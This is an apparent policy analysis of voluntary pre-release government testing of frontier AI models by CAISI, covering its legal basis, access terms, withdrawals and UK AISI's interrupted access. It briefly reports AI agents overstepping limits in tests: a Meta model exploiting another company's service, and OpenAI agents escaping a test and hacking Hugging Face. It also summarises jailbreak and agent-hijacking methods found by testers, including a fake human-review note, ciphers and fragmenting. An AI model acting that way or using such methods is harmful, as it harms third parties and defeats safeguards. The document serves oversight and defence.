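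GSA also has some influence through its USAi platform. In FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi*, a GSA official described the agency as a "curator of sorts" that decides which models to offer. Bordoloi (2026) reported in *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* that more than 25 agencies were using the platform by June 2026. GSA could decline to list a model that CAISI hasn't tested. This would put less pressure on companies than a purchasing ban, since agencies could still buy the model elsewhere.

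GSA's new contract clause for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, comes closer to giving the government a right of access. It took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers purchases where the model will receive or produce government data. The government "reserves the right to conduct automated assessments" of the model for safety, truthfulness, bias and other factors, and may suspend its use at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. A contractor must give 30 days' notice before it adds or replaces a model, as Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains. An agency could use that month to test the new model, but the developer may already have released it to everyone else.

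The same clause gives a small part of the AI Risk Management Framework contractual force. Contractors must pass certain duties on to subcontractors that handle government data while doing work described in an appendix to the framework. GSA's contract creates these duties, and NIST's appendix helps determine which companies have them.

Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck, a software security company, argues in CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access* that voluntary review won't affect market access until Congress acts. He is probably right about the market as a whole, but GSA's clause suggests that the executive branch could require testing for federal sales without Congress. A later administration could drop that requirement just as easily.

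A purchasing condition doesn't bind a developer that doesn't want federal customers. Such a developer could release a dangerous model to the public without breaking any contract. Even a developer that sells to the government might give up that business if it valued secrecy more, especially since OpenAI and Anthropic were offering agencies large discounts in 2025. And if the condition applied only to the models that agencies buy, a developer could release a model first and submit it for testing later, when an agency wanted to buy it.

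The government can also weaken its leverage as a customer by banning a company. CPO Magazine reported that in March 2026 the Trump administration labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used in autonomous weapons, and that Anthropic sued. The dispute also led to a governmentwide ban on the company. During such a ban, a rule that agencies may buy only tested models gives the company no reason to submit one for testing.

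## What does a company agree to when it lets CAISI test a model?

Federal purchasing rules don't require a CAISI test, so the centre relies on agreements it negotiates with developers. A developer that signs one gives CAISI access to its major models before and after release, and CAISI reports its findings to the developer. The developer still decides whether and when to release each model.

### From two developers to five

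On 29 August 2024 NIST announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI was then called the US AI Safety Institute. Each agreement was a memorandum of understanding that set a framework for the institute to "receive access to major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also research how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

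NIST said the agreements built on an executive order by President Biden and on voluntary commitments that developers had made to his administration. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the testing continued. The two companies later renegotiated their agreements to reflect Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which dates from July 2025. In May 2026, a spokesperson said that both partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The companies therefore probably settled the new terms between those two dates.

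On 5 May 2026 NIST added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* lists their purposes as sharing information, "driving voluntary product improvements" and helping the government understand AI capabilities and the state of international competition. The 2024 announcement didn't mention competition. A developer that signs now therefore also helps the government judge how American models compare with foreign ones.

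Microsoft's agreement covers joint work to test its frontier models, assess their safeguards and reduce risks to national security and public safety, according to Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Microsoft announced a similar agreement with UK AISI.

Tom's Hardware left Meta out of the five companies it counted when it concluded that every major American frontier developer was now taking part. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported that the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models in late June. Officials then invited the company to an August meeting about voluntary tests, according to CNA's *Meta, Anthropic invited to meet with Trump officials about AI safety testing*. It is unclear whether Meta has signed with CAISI since. NIST's announcements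 in 2024 and May 2026 don't name Amazon or Nvidia either.

Meta's absence would matter because its models can do real damage. *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reported that a Meta model exploited a security flaw in another company's service during a cybersecurity test.

Meta and Nvidia have signed the White House's AI accord, a separate voluntary pledge. Its signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Hiring an auditor doesn't commit a company to giving CAISI an unreleased model.

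### How a test proceeds

NIST's announcements don't set out a full procedure. Together with what OpenAI and Anthropic have published, though, they show the main steps.

CAISI and the developer first have to agree on which model to test and when. The 2024 announcement doesn't define a "major" new model or say how long before release CAISI should receive it. Even after the developer signs, CAISI relies heavily on its goodwill, because CAISI may not know what the developer is training. A reluctant company could describe a new model as a minor update, or hand it over a few days before the launch. It could also keep training the model after the test, so that customers get a slightly different version from the one CAISI tested.

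The next step is access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest account of what a developer may provide. Anthropic gave the two governments' testers:

- early versions of its safeguards, before it put them into use;
- several configurations of its models, from completely unprotected to fully protected;
- internal documents on the design of its safeguards, their known weaknesses and the requests that its policies prohibit;
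- live scores from its classifiers, which are programs that check a conversation for harmful content.

The unprotected versions let CAISI test what a model can do separately from how well its safeguards hold. If an ordinary model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester can't tell whether it is unable to answer or its safeguards blocked the answer. A "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't restricted in the usual way, will try to answer. If the answer is good, the tester knows that public safety depends on the safeguards and can start attacking them.

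Anthropic's testers could first develop an attack against an unprotected model and then refine it against stronger and stronger defences. The classifier scores showed them how close a failed attack had come to succeeding. A real attacker would have none of this help, so criminals might not have soon found the weaknesses that testers find this way. But the extra help seems a fair way to make up for testers having only weeks when attackers may have years.

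OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for the British institute, including helpful-only models. OpenAI also switched off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts for suspicious behaviour. The paper gives less detail about CAISI's access, though it mentions early use of one product, ChatGPT Agent. Neither company describes handing over a copy of a model's parameters.

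Some tests may take place on classified systems. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the three companies' models "will be tested in classified environments", but NIST says only that the agreements "support" such testing. Classified testing is useful because a good question about weapons can itself contain secret information. For example, an evaluator testing whether a model can correct a flaw in a nuclear weapon design can't send the design to a company's ordinary servers.

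Unclassified tests also put secrets at risk. If CAISI sends its private questions to a model on the developer's computers, the developer might be able to record them and use them to train later models. If the developer instead sends the model to CAISI, it risks exposing its most valuable product. In March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to Edwards. Such methods could reduce how much each side has to trust the other.

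Evaluators from other agencies may also take part. CAISI convenes them through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which NIST set up in November 2024 with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Borrowing these people makes sense, because a centre with $10 million a year can't employ its own specialists in nuclear physics, virology and every other relevant field. But a company that signs with NIST, a non-regulatory laboratory, may also be showing its model to agencies with very different jobs from NIST's. NIST hasn't explained in its announcements what those agencies may do with the information.

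Testing a model with few safeguards is risky. In Meta's case, Pardesi and Dey reported that Irregular, an outside cybersecurity evaluator, had misconfigured the test and given the model access to the internet. Anthropic had disclosed incidents with the same cause a week earlier. A developer that lends CAISI such a model would want to know who is responsible for containing it.

Finally, CAISI gives the developer its findings, and this exchange can be ongoing. Anthropic says it kept daily contact with the government teams during critical phases. OpenAI met with UK AISI roughly weekly in the months before it released GPT-5. Both companies say ongoing work is more useful than a single evaluation before launch, because testers need time to learn how a system works.

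### What CAISI can do with a bad result

If CAISI finds two weeks before a launch that a model can help an amateur disable a water system, it can tell the developer, recommend stronger safeguards or a delay, and offer to test a corrected version. It can also alert the other agencies on the taskforce, but it can't order the developer to delay the launch.

An MOU could include a developer's promise not to release a model until CAISI has finished testing it. NIST has announced no such promise, and its phrase "voluntary product improvements" suggests that the developer decides what to do about the findings. Even if a developer had made such a promise, CAISI might not be able to enforce it.

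Still, a developer could find a CAISI warning hard to ignore. If the model later caused the harm CAISI had predicted, the warning could become evidence in a lawsuit against the developer. The findings may also reach officials with more power than NIST. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the administration had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. This arrangement might give CAISI's advice more weight, but it could also make companies less candid if they see the testers as political staff.

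CAISI could also put pressure on a developer by publishing a bad result, if the agreement allows it. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on their pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but customers couldn't read either report until after the model had launched.

### What the written terms may look like

NIST doesn't appear to have published the text of any of these MOUs. The White House also developed a framework for separate voluntary tests under a June 2026 executive order. It finalised the framework in August but hadn't released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

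The best available guide is a different kind of agreement, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Section 3710a of Title 15 of the U.S. Code lets federal agencies authorise their laboratories to sign CRADAs with companies, universities, state governments and others. The laboratory and the company can both contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property to a specified research project. The company can also contribute money, but the laboratory can't give money to the company.

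Model testing would fit this arrangement fairly easily. The developer would provide access to the model and some of its engineers' time, and CAISI would provide testers, questions and computing equipment. The law leaves most of the terms for the two parties to negotiate.

NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018) is a general template for agreements with a single company. An agreement takes effect only when all parties have signed it. The template allows for exceptions to its standard terms and puts the details of the work in a research plan in an appendix. If CAISI used this format, the research plan would be the natural place to name the model, the dates and the form of access.

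Under section 3710a, a laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it obtains from its partner under a CRADA. This would include an unreleased model's design or planned launch date.

**Publication.** The laboratory may also protect information from the joint research for up to five years, if that information would have counted as confidential had it come from the company. The protection can include an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. CAISI could therefore withhold some of its own test results from journalists until long after the model was obsolete, though the law doesn't require it to.

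**Intellectual property.** The agreement must give the company the option of an exclusive licence to any invention that laboratory employees make under it. The licence covers a field that the parties agree on beforehand, and the government keeps the right to use the invention. If CAISI's staff invented a better method of detecting misuse while working with one developer, that developer might get exclusive commercial rights to it. CAISI would presumably want every developer to use such a method, so it would have good reason to define the field narrowly.

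The statute's protections may or may not apply to the testing MOUs. The law defines a CRADA by what the parties contribute and do, not by the document's title, so an MOU might qualify. If it doesn't, the developer has to rely on the wording of the MOU and on general laws such as the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority.

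NIST uses cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) for other AI work. It says organisations that join its AI consortium generally have to sign one and may contribute expertise, products, data or models. Amazon, Meta and Nvidia were members in 2024, but joining the consortium is a much smaller commitment than submitting a frontier model before release.

### What the tests have found

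NIST's May 2026 announcement doesn't list CAISI's 40-odd evaluations, or say how many took place before release or how often a developer changed a model as a result. The number shows that the centre is active, but it is little evidence of the centre's effect.

In 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse websites and carry out tasks for a user. Its testers first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, and the combined attack worked about half the time.

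An attacker using this method could, under certain circumstances, have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent could reach during a session. The attacker could also have impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

The discovery probably came after the launch. OpenAI says that early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system worked, and that the team attacked the released version later. Users may therefore have had a vulnerable product for a time.

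The second case concerns Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, and a universal jailbreak works for many different harmful requests. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of the classifiers, some of them before Anthropic deployed them on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic describes these weaknesses and its responses:

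| What the testers found | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| A false note that a human had reviewed the material could get it past the classifiers | Patched the weakness |
| A universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges so that the classifiers missed them | Restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack |
| Ciphers and substituted characters could disguise harmful requests | Improved its detection of disguised content |
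| Harmful text could pass in harmless-looking fragments | Made targeted changes to its filters |
| An automated system could turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was still using the result to improve its safeguards in September 2025 |

Anthropic credits these findings to the American and British teams together, so it is hard to tell how much CAISI contributed.

Almost all public information about these flaws comes from the companies whose systems had them. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the work led to security improvements, but it describes none of the flaws and refers readers to the companies' blog posts. Companies have a reason to write about problems they have solved, but they would be less likely to publish a finding they disputed or couldn't fix.

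I think the accounts are nonetheless credible on the main point, which is that the testers found real flaws.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of the testing are specific, and both companies admit to weaknesses that a rival could use against them. But the cases don't show whether a developer would voluntarily follow more expensive advice, such as a recommendation to postpone a major launch for three months. Both companies wanted to fix their safeguards anyway, and the repairs didn't require them to give up a product.

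### Testing open-weight models without permission

CAISI needs no agreement to test a published open-weight model. It can run the model on its own computers for as long as it likes, without showing the developer its questions. It can also remove many of the safeguards by training the model further, so it doesn't need the developer to provide a version without them.

CAISI has disclosed much more about these tests. Nextgov/FCW reported that CAISI had found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek underperformed in areas such as accuracy, security and cost efficiency. In its 2025 report on three DeepSeek models, CAISI found that the most secure one complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, while the American models in the comparison complied with 8 percent.

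CAISI's results for DeepSeek's models call for some caution, because CAISI works for an administration that wants American AI to beat its Chinese competitors. However, anyone with enough computing power can download the same models and check the results, which outsiders can't do when CAISI tests an unreleased American model.

When CAISI tests a model without the developer's permission, it gets no internal documents and no help from the developer's engineers, and the developer has made no commitment to consider its findings. The test also comes too late to keep a dangerous model off people's computers.

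CAISI needs the developer's consent to test an open-weight model before release, just as it does for a closed model. Officials told developers that the White House's voluntary testing framework would not cover open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Pardesi and Dey. This exemption is strange if the aim is to catch dangerous capabilities in time, because open-weight models are the hardest for a developer to fix after release.

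## What happens when a company or the government withdraws?

A developer that has agreed to let CAISI test its models can openly end the agreement, and so can the government. Either can also leave the agreement in place but stop cooperating. For example, the developer might hold back one model, or the government might keep the results secret.

### Would the agreement hold up in court?

A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce. Broadly, both sides must intend to be bound, agree on definite terms and exchange something of value. If the federal government is a party, the official who signs must also have actual authority to commit it. These conditions matter more than the document's title, so an MOU could be a contract if its terms were firm enough. People who draft MOUs usually try to prevent this by writing that the parties "intend" to cooperate, and they often add that the document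 creates no enforceable obligations.

CAISI's testing agreements look hard to enforce. NIST's 2024 announcement left key terms undefined, such as which new models count as "major", and courts often decline to enforce promises that vague.

Even with a binding contract, CAISI might not get the model. The usual remedy for breach is money to cover the loss, and CAISI loses no profit when a developer withholds a model. CAISI could argue that money is therefore inadequate and that the court should order access, but judges are reluctant to make an unwilling partner cooperate for weeks on a delicate project. A developer would face the same problem if the government stopped testing, because contract claims against the United States also mostly lead to money.

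A CRADA, which NIST requires members of its AI consortium to sign, is closer to an ordinary contract. In *Spectrum Sciences & Software v. United States* (2008), the Court of Federal Claims found that the Air Force had breached a CRADA by disclosing a company's proprietary information. A developer with a CRADA could therefore have a claim if CAISI disclosed its proprietary information.

Federal laboratories' CRADAs usually let either side end the agreement on written notice, often 30 days, without giving a reason. The laboratory offers no warranty on its results, and the company often agrees to cover claims that arise from its own use of them. The project's leaders try to settle disputes before more senior officials take them up. NIST may have negotiated different terms for frontier models. Under the usual terms, though, a developer could give notice a month before it finished training a model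 and have no obligation to CAISI when the model was ready.

### What ends and what survives

When a developer leaves, CAISI loses its access to future models, but some duties and some knowledge remain. The details depend on the agreement, but the likely position is this:

| Subject | After the agreement ends |
|---|---|
| New models | CAISI has no claim to them |
| Test accounts and unprotected versions | The developer can switch them off |
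| Internal documents | The developer can ask for them back if the agreement allows it |
| Trade secrets that CAISI has learned | CAISI's staff must still protect them |
| CAISI's test results | CAISI probably keeps them, but may be unable to publish them |
| Rights to joint inventions | They usually continue on the agreed terms |

Federal law restricts the destruction of government records, so CAISI can't simply delete its notes at a departing company's request. But old results quickly become less useful. The UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, sent after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in spring 2026, gave UK AISI's estimate that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, down from its previous estimate of eight. If a tester lost access for a year, capabilities would double three times at the faster rate, making the newest models about eight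 times as capable as the last ones it had examined.

### Four ways to stop cooperating

The clearest way to withdraw is to formally terminate a testing agreement, but neither NIST nor any American developer appears to have announced the end of one. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements but stayed in them.

In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Two people familiar with CAISI's role told Transformer that the centre was still testing frontier models, though the removal might have looked like a termination of the agreements.

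A developer can also keep its agreement and decline to submit one model. There is no well-documented case of an American company doing this to CAISI. In the best-known refusal, Anthropic did not give the British institute Mythos 5.1 before the model's launch in September 2026.

Other refusals could easily have gone unnoticed, because NIST doesn't announce which models developers have offered or withheld. The British government is just as discreet. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The minister replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

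Late or limited access is even harder to detect, and a developer has less to lose from it than from an open refusal because the company can still say that it took part. CAISI isn't known to have complained publicly about such treatment. Transformer reported that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Poor access could explain the difference, but so could CAISI's smaller resources. UK AISI has more than three times as many staff and a much larger budget. CAISI may also have found flaws that the companies didn't publish.

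Of the four, only withdrawal by the government has clear American examples. In 2026 the Trump administration removed one of CAISI's directors and reportedly stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. It also interrupted another country's testing of American models.

### Britain's interrupted access

UK AISI, like CAISI, relies on voluntary agreements, and for a while these worked very well. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

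Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said the model had relaxed safeguards and was available only to approved partners. It was also the first Anthropic model that UK AISI did not get to evaluate before release. The Financial Times broke the story and reported that comparable American organisations got access, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

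Anthropic gave no public explanation. The Cabinet Office said the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with the company, and neither side said the relationship had ended, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* identified Politico's sources as a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. Kelly (2026) relayed in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. The official said that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier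 model.

A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House didn't immediately respond. The British government said its institute was still working closely with the US government and both companies.

It is less clear what the two companies withheld. Kelly linked the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which all launched on 22 September. Nobody has publicly confirmed that UK AISI asked for those models and didn't get them. The only confirmed case is Mythos 5.1. In a letter published in September, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest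 AI models, minister says*.

Mythos 5.1 launched 23 days before Politico's report. The White House may have made a similar request about it earlier, as the official's remark about a standing policy suggests, or Anthropic may have made the decision itself. If the policy covered every frontier model, American reviewers presumably saw Mythos and Fable before the British did. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that the June 2026 executive order had already proposed a voluntary preview for the US government ahead of any other "trusted partner".

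The interruption ended, at least officially, on 12 October, when Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. His announcement came 18 days after Politico's report, but the White House may have made its request well before that report. Narayan didn't list the other models, so it is unclear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

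UK AISI could do little in the meantime because it has no legal power to demand a model. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether it would get such powers, the government replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The institute could keep studying the models it already had, and it could test the September releases once they were on sale, with no more access than other customers. Its MOU with CAISI on sharing research and model testing evidently didn't prevent the White House's request.

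Ministers had to solve the problem through diplomacy. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, the Telegraph reported that Narayan had lobbied for the change, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping the talks. Few countries have such help available. Narayan was confident that the institute could test the latest models, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

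The White House reportedly asked, rather than ordered, the developers to wait. But earlier in the year the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals, so the company had good reason to take a request seriously. UK AISI's agreements were with the developers, and did not protect it if the US government put pressure on them.

By then, the restrictions on Mythos had unsettled national AI safety institutes, the head of South Korea's institute told Yoo (2026) in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*. Delegates at a meeting in Seoul wanted access to relevant US government information before Washington took similar action again.

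### New directors and fewer reports at CAISI

In April 2026 the Commerce Department put Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, in charge of CAISI. He had moved across the country and given up shares in Anthropic to take the job, according to Tom's Hardware. He held it for four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House forced him out after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute.

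Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over as CAISI director about a week after the Post's report and resigned in July. A Commerce official said everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head while he looked for a permanent director.

There is no sign that developers stopped submitting models because of these changes. The changes could still do damage over time, since a company that lends out an unreleased model has to trust the people who handle it. Burns's removal also makes recruitment harder. Many of the people who know most about frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and they may hesitate to give up shares for a job that could end within a week.

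The reported limits on publication probably affected the public more. On 9 June Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the June executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about the report on 26 June. He supported a role for the National Security Agency (NSA), which the order had assigned part of the work of assessing AI models' cyber capabilities, but he wanted CAISI to work alongside it. He also asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". His main example was CAISI's work on DeepSeek, in which it had warned American businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models.

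A pause can make sense for some results. A report that a particular model is unusually good at breaking into power companies would help attackers choose their tools. Publishing how accurate or expensive a Chinese model is seems less dangerous, particularly when anyone can download the model and measure it.

The pause doesn't appear to have broken any agreement with a developer. Testing could continue, and companies could still receive their results privately. But CAISI lost one of its few ways to pressure a company that ignored a warning, and developers lost the chance of a favourable public report from the government, which can help to sell a model.

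Transformer found that CAISI also had only a minor role in some important decisions, when the administration restricted Mythos and Fable and when it delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but the findings apparently had little influence on the outcome. Developers may see less reason to submit a model if the results don't affect what the government does.

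### How the option to leave limits the tester

An example with invented numbers shows why a developer might accept a short test and refuse a thorough one. Suppose a serious flaw in a new model would cost its developer $400 million in lawsuits, repairs and lost customers if it were discovered after launch. A four-week test by CAISI has a 5 percent chance of catching such a flaw before launch, so it saves the developer $20 million on average. A one-week test has half that chance and saves $10 million on average.

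Either test also earns the developer another $10 million by improving its reputation. The amount is the same for both because customers can't tell how thorough the test was. Each week of delay costs $5 million if no rival is close to launching, and $15 million if a rival is about to launch without testing.

| Invented figures, in millions of dollars | Four weeks, no close rival | Four weeks, rival skips testing | One week, rival skips testing |
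|---|---|---|---|
| Average saving from flaws caught | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Value to reputation | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of delay | −20 | −60 | −15 |
| Net result for the developer | +10 | −30 | +5 |

Without a close rival, the developer gains from the four-week test. If it has a close rival that skips testing, it would rather have no test than a four-week one, but it still gains from a one-week test. CAISI can't compel the developer to test, so in that case it would do best to ask for one week. If it insisted on four, the developer could withdraw and CAISI would learn nothing about the model.

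Suppose the flaw would also cost other people $2 billion, which the developer would never have to repay. The four-week test prevents $100 million of that harm on average, and the one-week test prevents $50 million. The longer test would therefore save the public an extra $50 million and cost the developer an extra $35 million. It is worth having overall, but the developer has no financial reason to agree to it.

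Losing customers to the rival accounts for most of the difference. If both companies had to test for four weeks, neither would lose customers to the other during that time. The cost of delay would fall to $5 million a week, and each company would have a net gain of $10 million. They could get the same result by agreeing voluntarily to test, but only if each trusted the other not to launch early.

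The same reasoning applies when CAISI asks for something other than time. If a developer shares an unprotected version of its model, that version could leak, and if it promises to let CAISI publish its findings, they could lead to embarrassing headlines. CAISI has to keep the total burden below what the test is worth to the developer.

However, CAISI can improve its position without legal power. It can offer expertise that a company can't easily buy, such as classified knowledge of weapons. It can also start work while the developer is still training the model, so that testing adds little or no delay. OpenAI and Anthropic both preferred this kind of ongoing work to a single evaluation before launch. If most testing happened that way, the example's estimates of the costs of delay would be far too high.

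### How well has voluntary testing worked?

The best argument for voluntary testing is its speed. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that UK AISI published its evaluation of Mythos within a week, warning that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. The British government shared the findings with business leaders the week after Anthropic's announcement. A legislature would have struggled to define a dangerous model in that time, let alone require a company to submit one.

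Voluntary testing may also make companies more candid. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes the deep access to their systems that developers gave American and British testers in 2025. A company compelled to cooperate might have its lawyers check each document and hand over only what the law required. The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that year support this argument, although both companies chose what to publish.

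Flexibility has also helped, since CAISI was able to add three developers in May 2026 and update its terms with two others without a vote in Congress. But the administration also changed the centre's leadership and paused its reports without one.

Concern for reputation is a weaker safeguard than it seems. It gives companies a reason to take part in testing, and some advertise the results. But a company suffers for refusing only if people find out, and governments rarely reveal who has refused. Even when the news about Mythos 5.1 came out, Anthropic faced some bad publicity but no obvious penalty.

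Critics in Parliament have doubted whether voluntary testing is enough. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that UK AISI's pre-release analysis of AI models hadn't stopped xAI's chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. Her example is not entirely fair to the institute, because testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks or weapons wouldn't reveal that problem. Mandatory testing might not have prevented it either, unless the law required testers to look for it and someone had the power to order a fix.

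Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, challenged the voluntary approach more strongly in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan dated 4 September. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering new legal requirements. The harm happened during a test, so even a compulsory check just before release could have come too late.

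Voluntary testing has worked well when the developer wanted to fix its model's flaws and no government objected, but it is unproven with a reluctant company. No refusals are publicly known in the United States, but this is only mildly reassuring, since neither CAISI nor the developers would have to disclose one.

A law requiring companies to submit their models would deal with refusals by developers. It would not necessarily have prevented the 2026 changes at CAISI, which the administration made itself. To prevent such changes, Congress would also have to place duties on the government, such as running the tests and publishing whatever results it safely could.

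## Can the President make testing mandatory by executive order?

An executive order is a written instruction from the President to the officials who work under him. It can direct the Secretary of Commerce to offer tests for AI models, but it can require private companies to submit their models for testing only if Congress, or more rarely the Constitution, has given the President that power.

### Truman and the steel mills

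The main precedent is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, a strike threatened to close most American steel mills. President Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons, so he ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize the mills and keep them running. The steel companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the President's power to issue such an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself". No statute allowed the seizure, and the Court held that a president's command of the armed forces doesn't let him take over factories at home to prevent a strike.

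Courts today mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, under which a president's power to act depends on what Congress has done. That power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the President goes against Congress's wishes. In 1947 Congress had considered letting the government seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it, so Truman was in the weakest position.

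An order requiring developers to submit their models to CAISI would probably fail too. Congress hasn't rejected compulsory testing, so the President would be in a somewhat stronger position than Truman was. But no statute would authorize the order, and it would be hard to argue that national security alone was enough, since Truman lost that argument during the Korean War.

Truman could have tried to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, which then included a power to seize property. But his lawyers admitted that he hadn't met its conditions and called its procedures too slow for the crisis. Congress let the seizure power expire in 1953. Other parts of the act survived, and President Biden used one of them for AI.

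### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is best known for letting the President make companies accept government orders for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Section 705 is more useful for AI. It lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, and inspect a company's records, premises or property. Anyone who deliberately refuses commits a crime and risks a fine or up to a year in prison.

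The information must be necessary or appropriate for administering or enforcing the act, which exists to ensure that American industry can meet the needs of national defence. Congress has defined national defence broadly to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure such as power grids. The President may delegate his powers under the act to other officials. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, has long used section 705 to survey defence suppliers, for example to find out whether they depend on a single foreign factory for a part.

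### Biden's reporting requirement

Under the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most powerful AI models. The companies had to report:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it from attack;
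- who owned and held the models' weights, or internal parameters, and how they protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour, and any steps taken to reduce the dangers.

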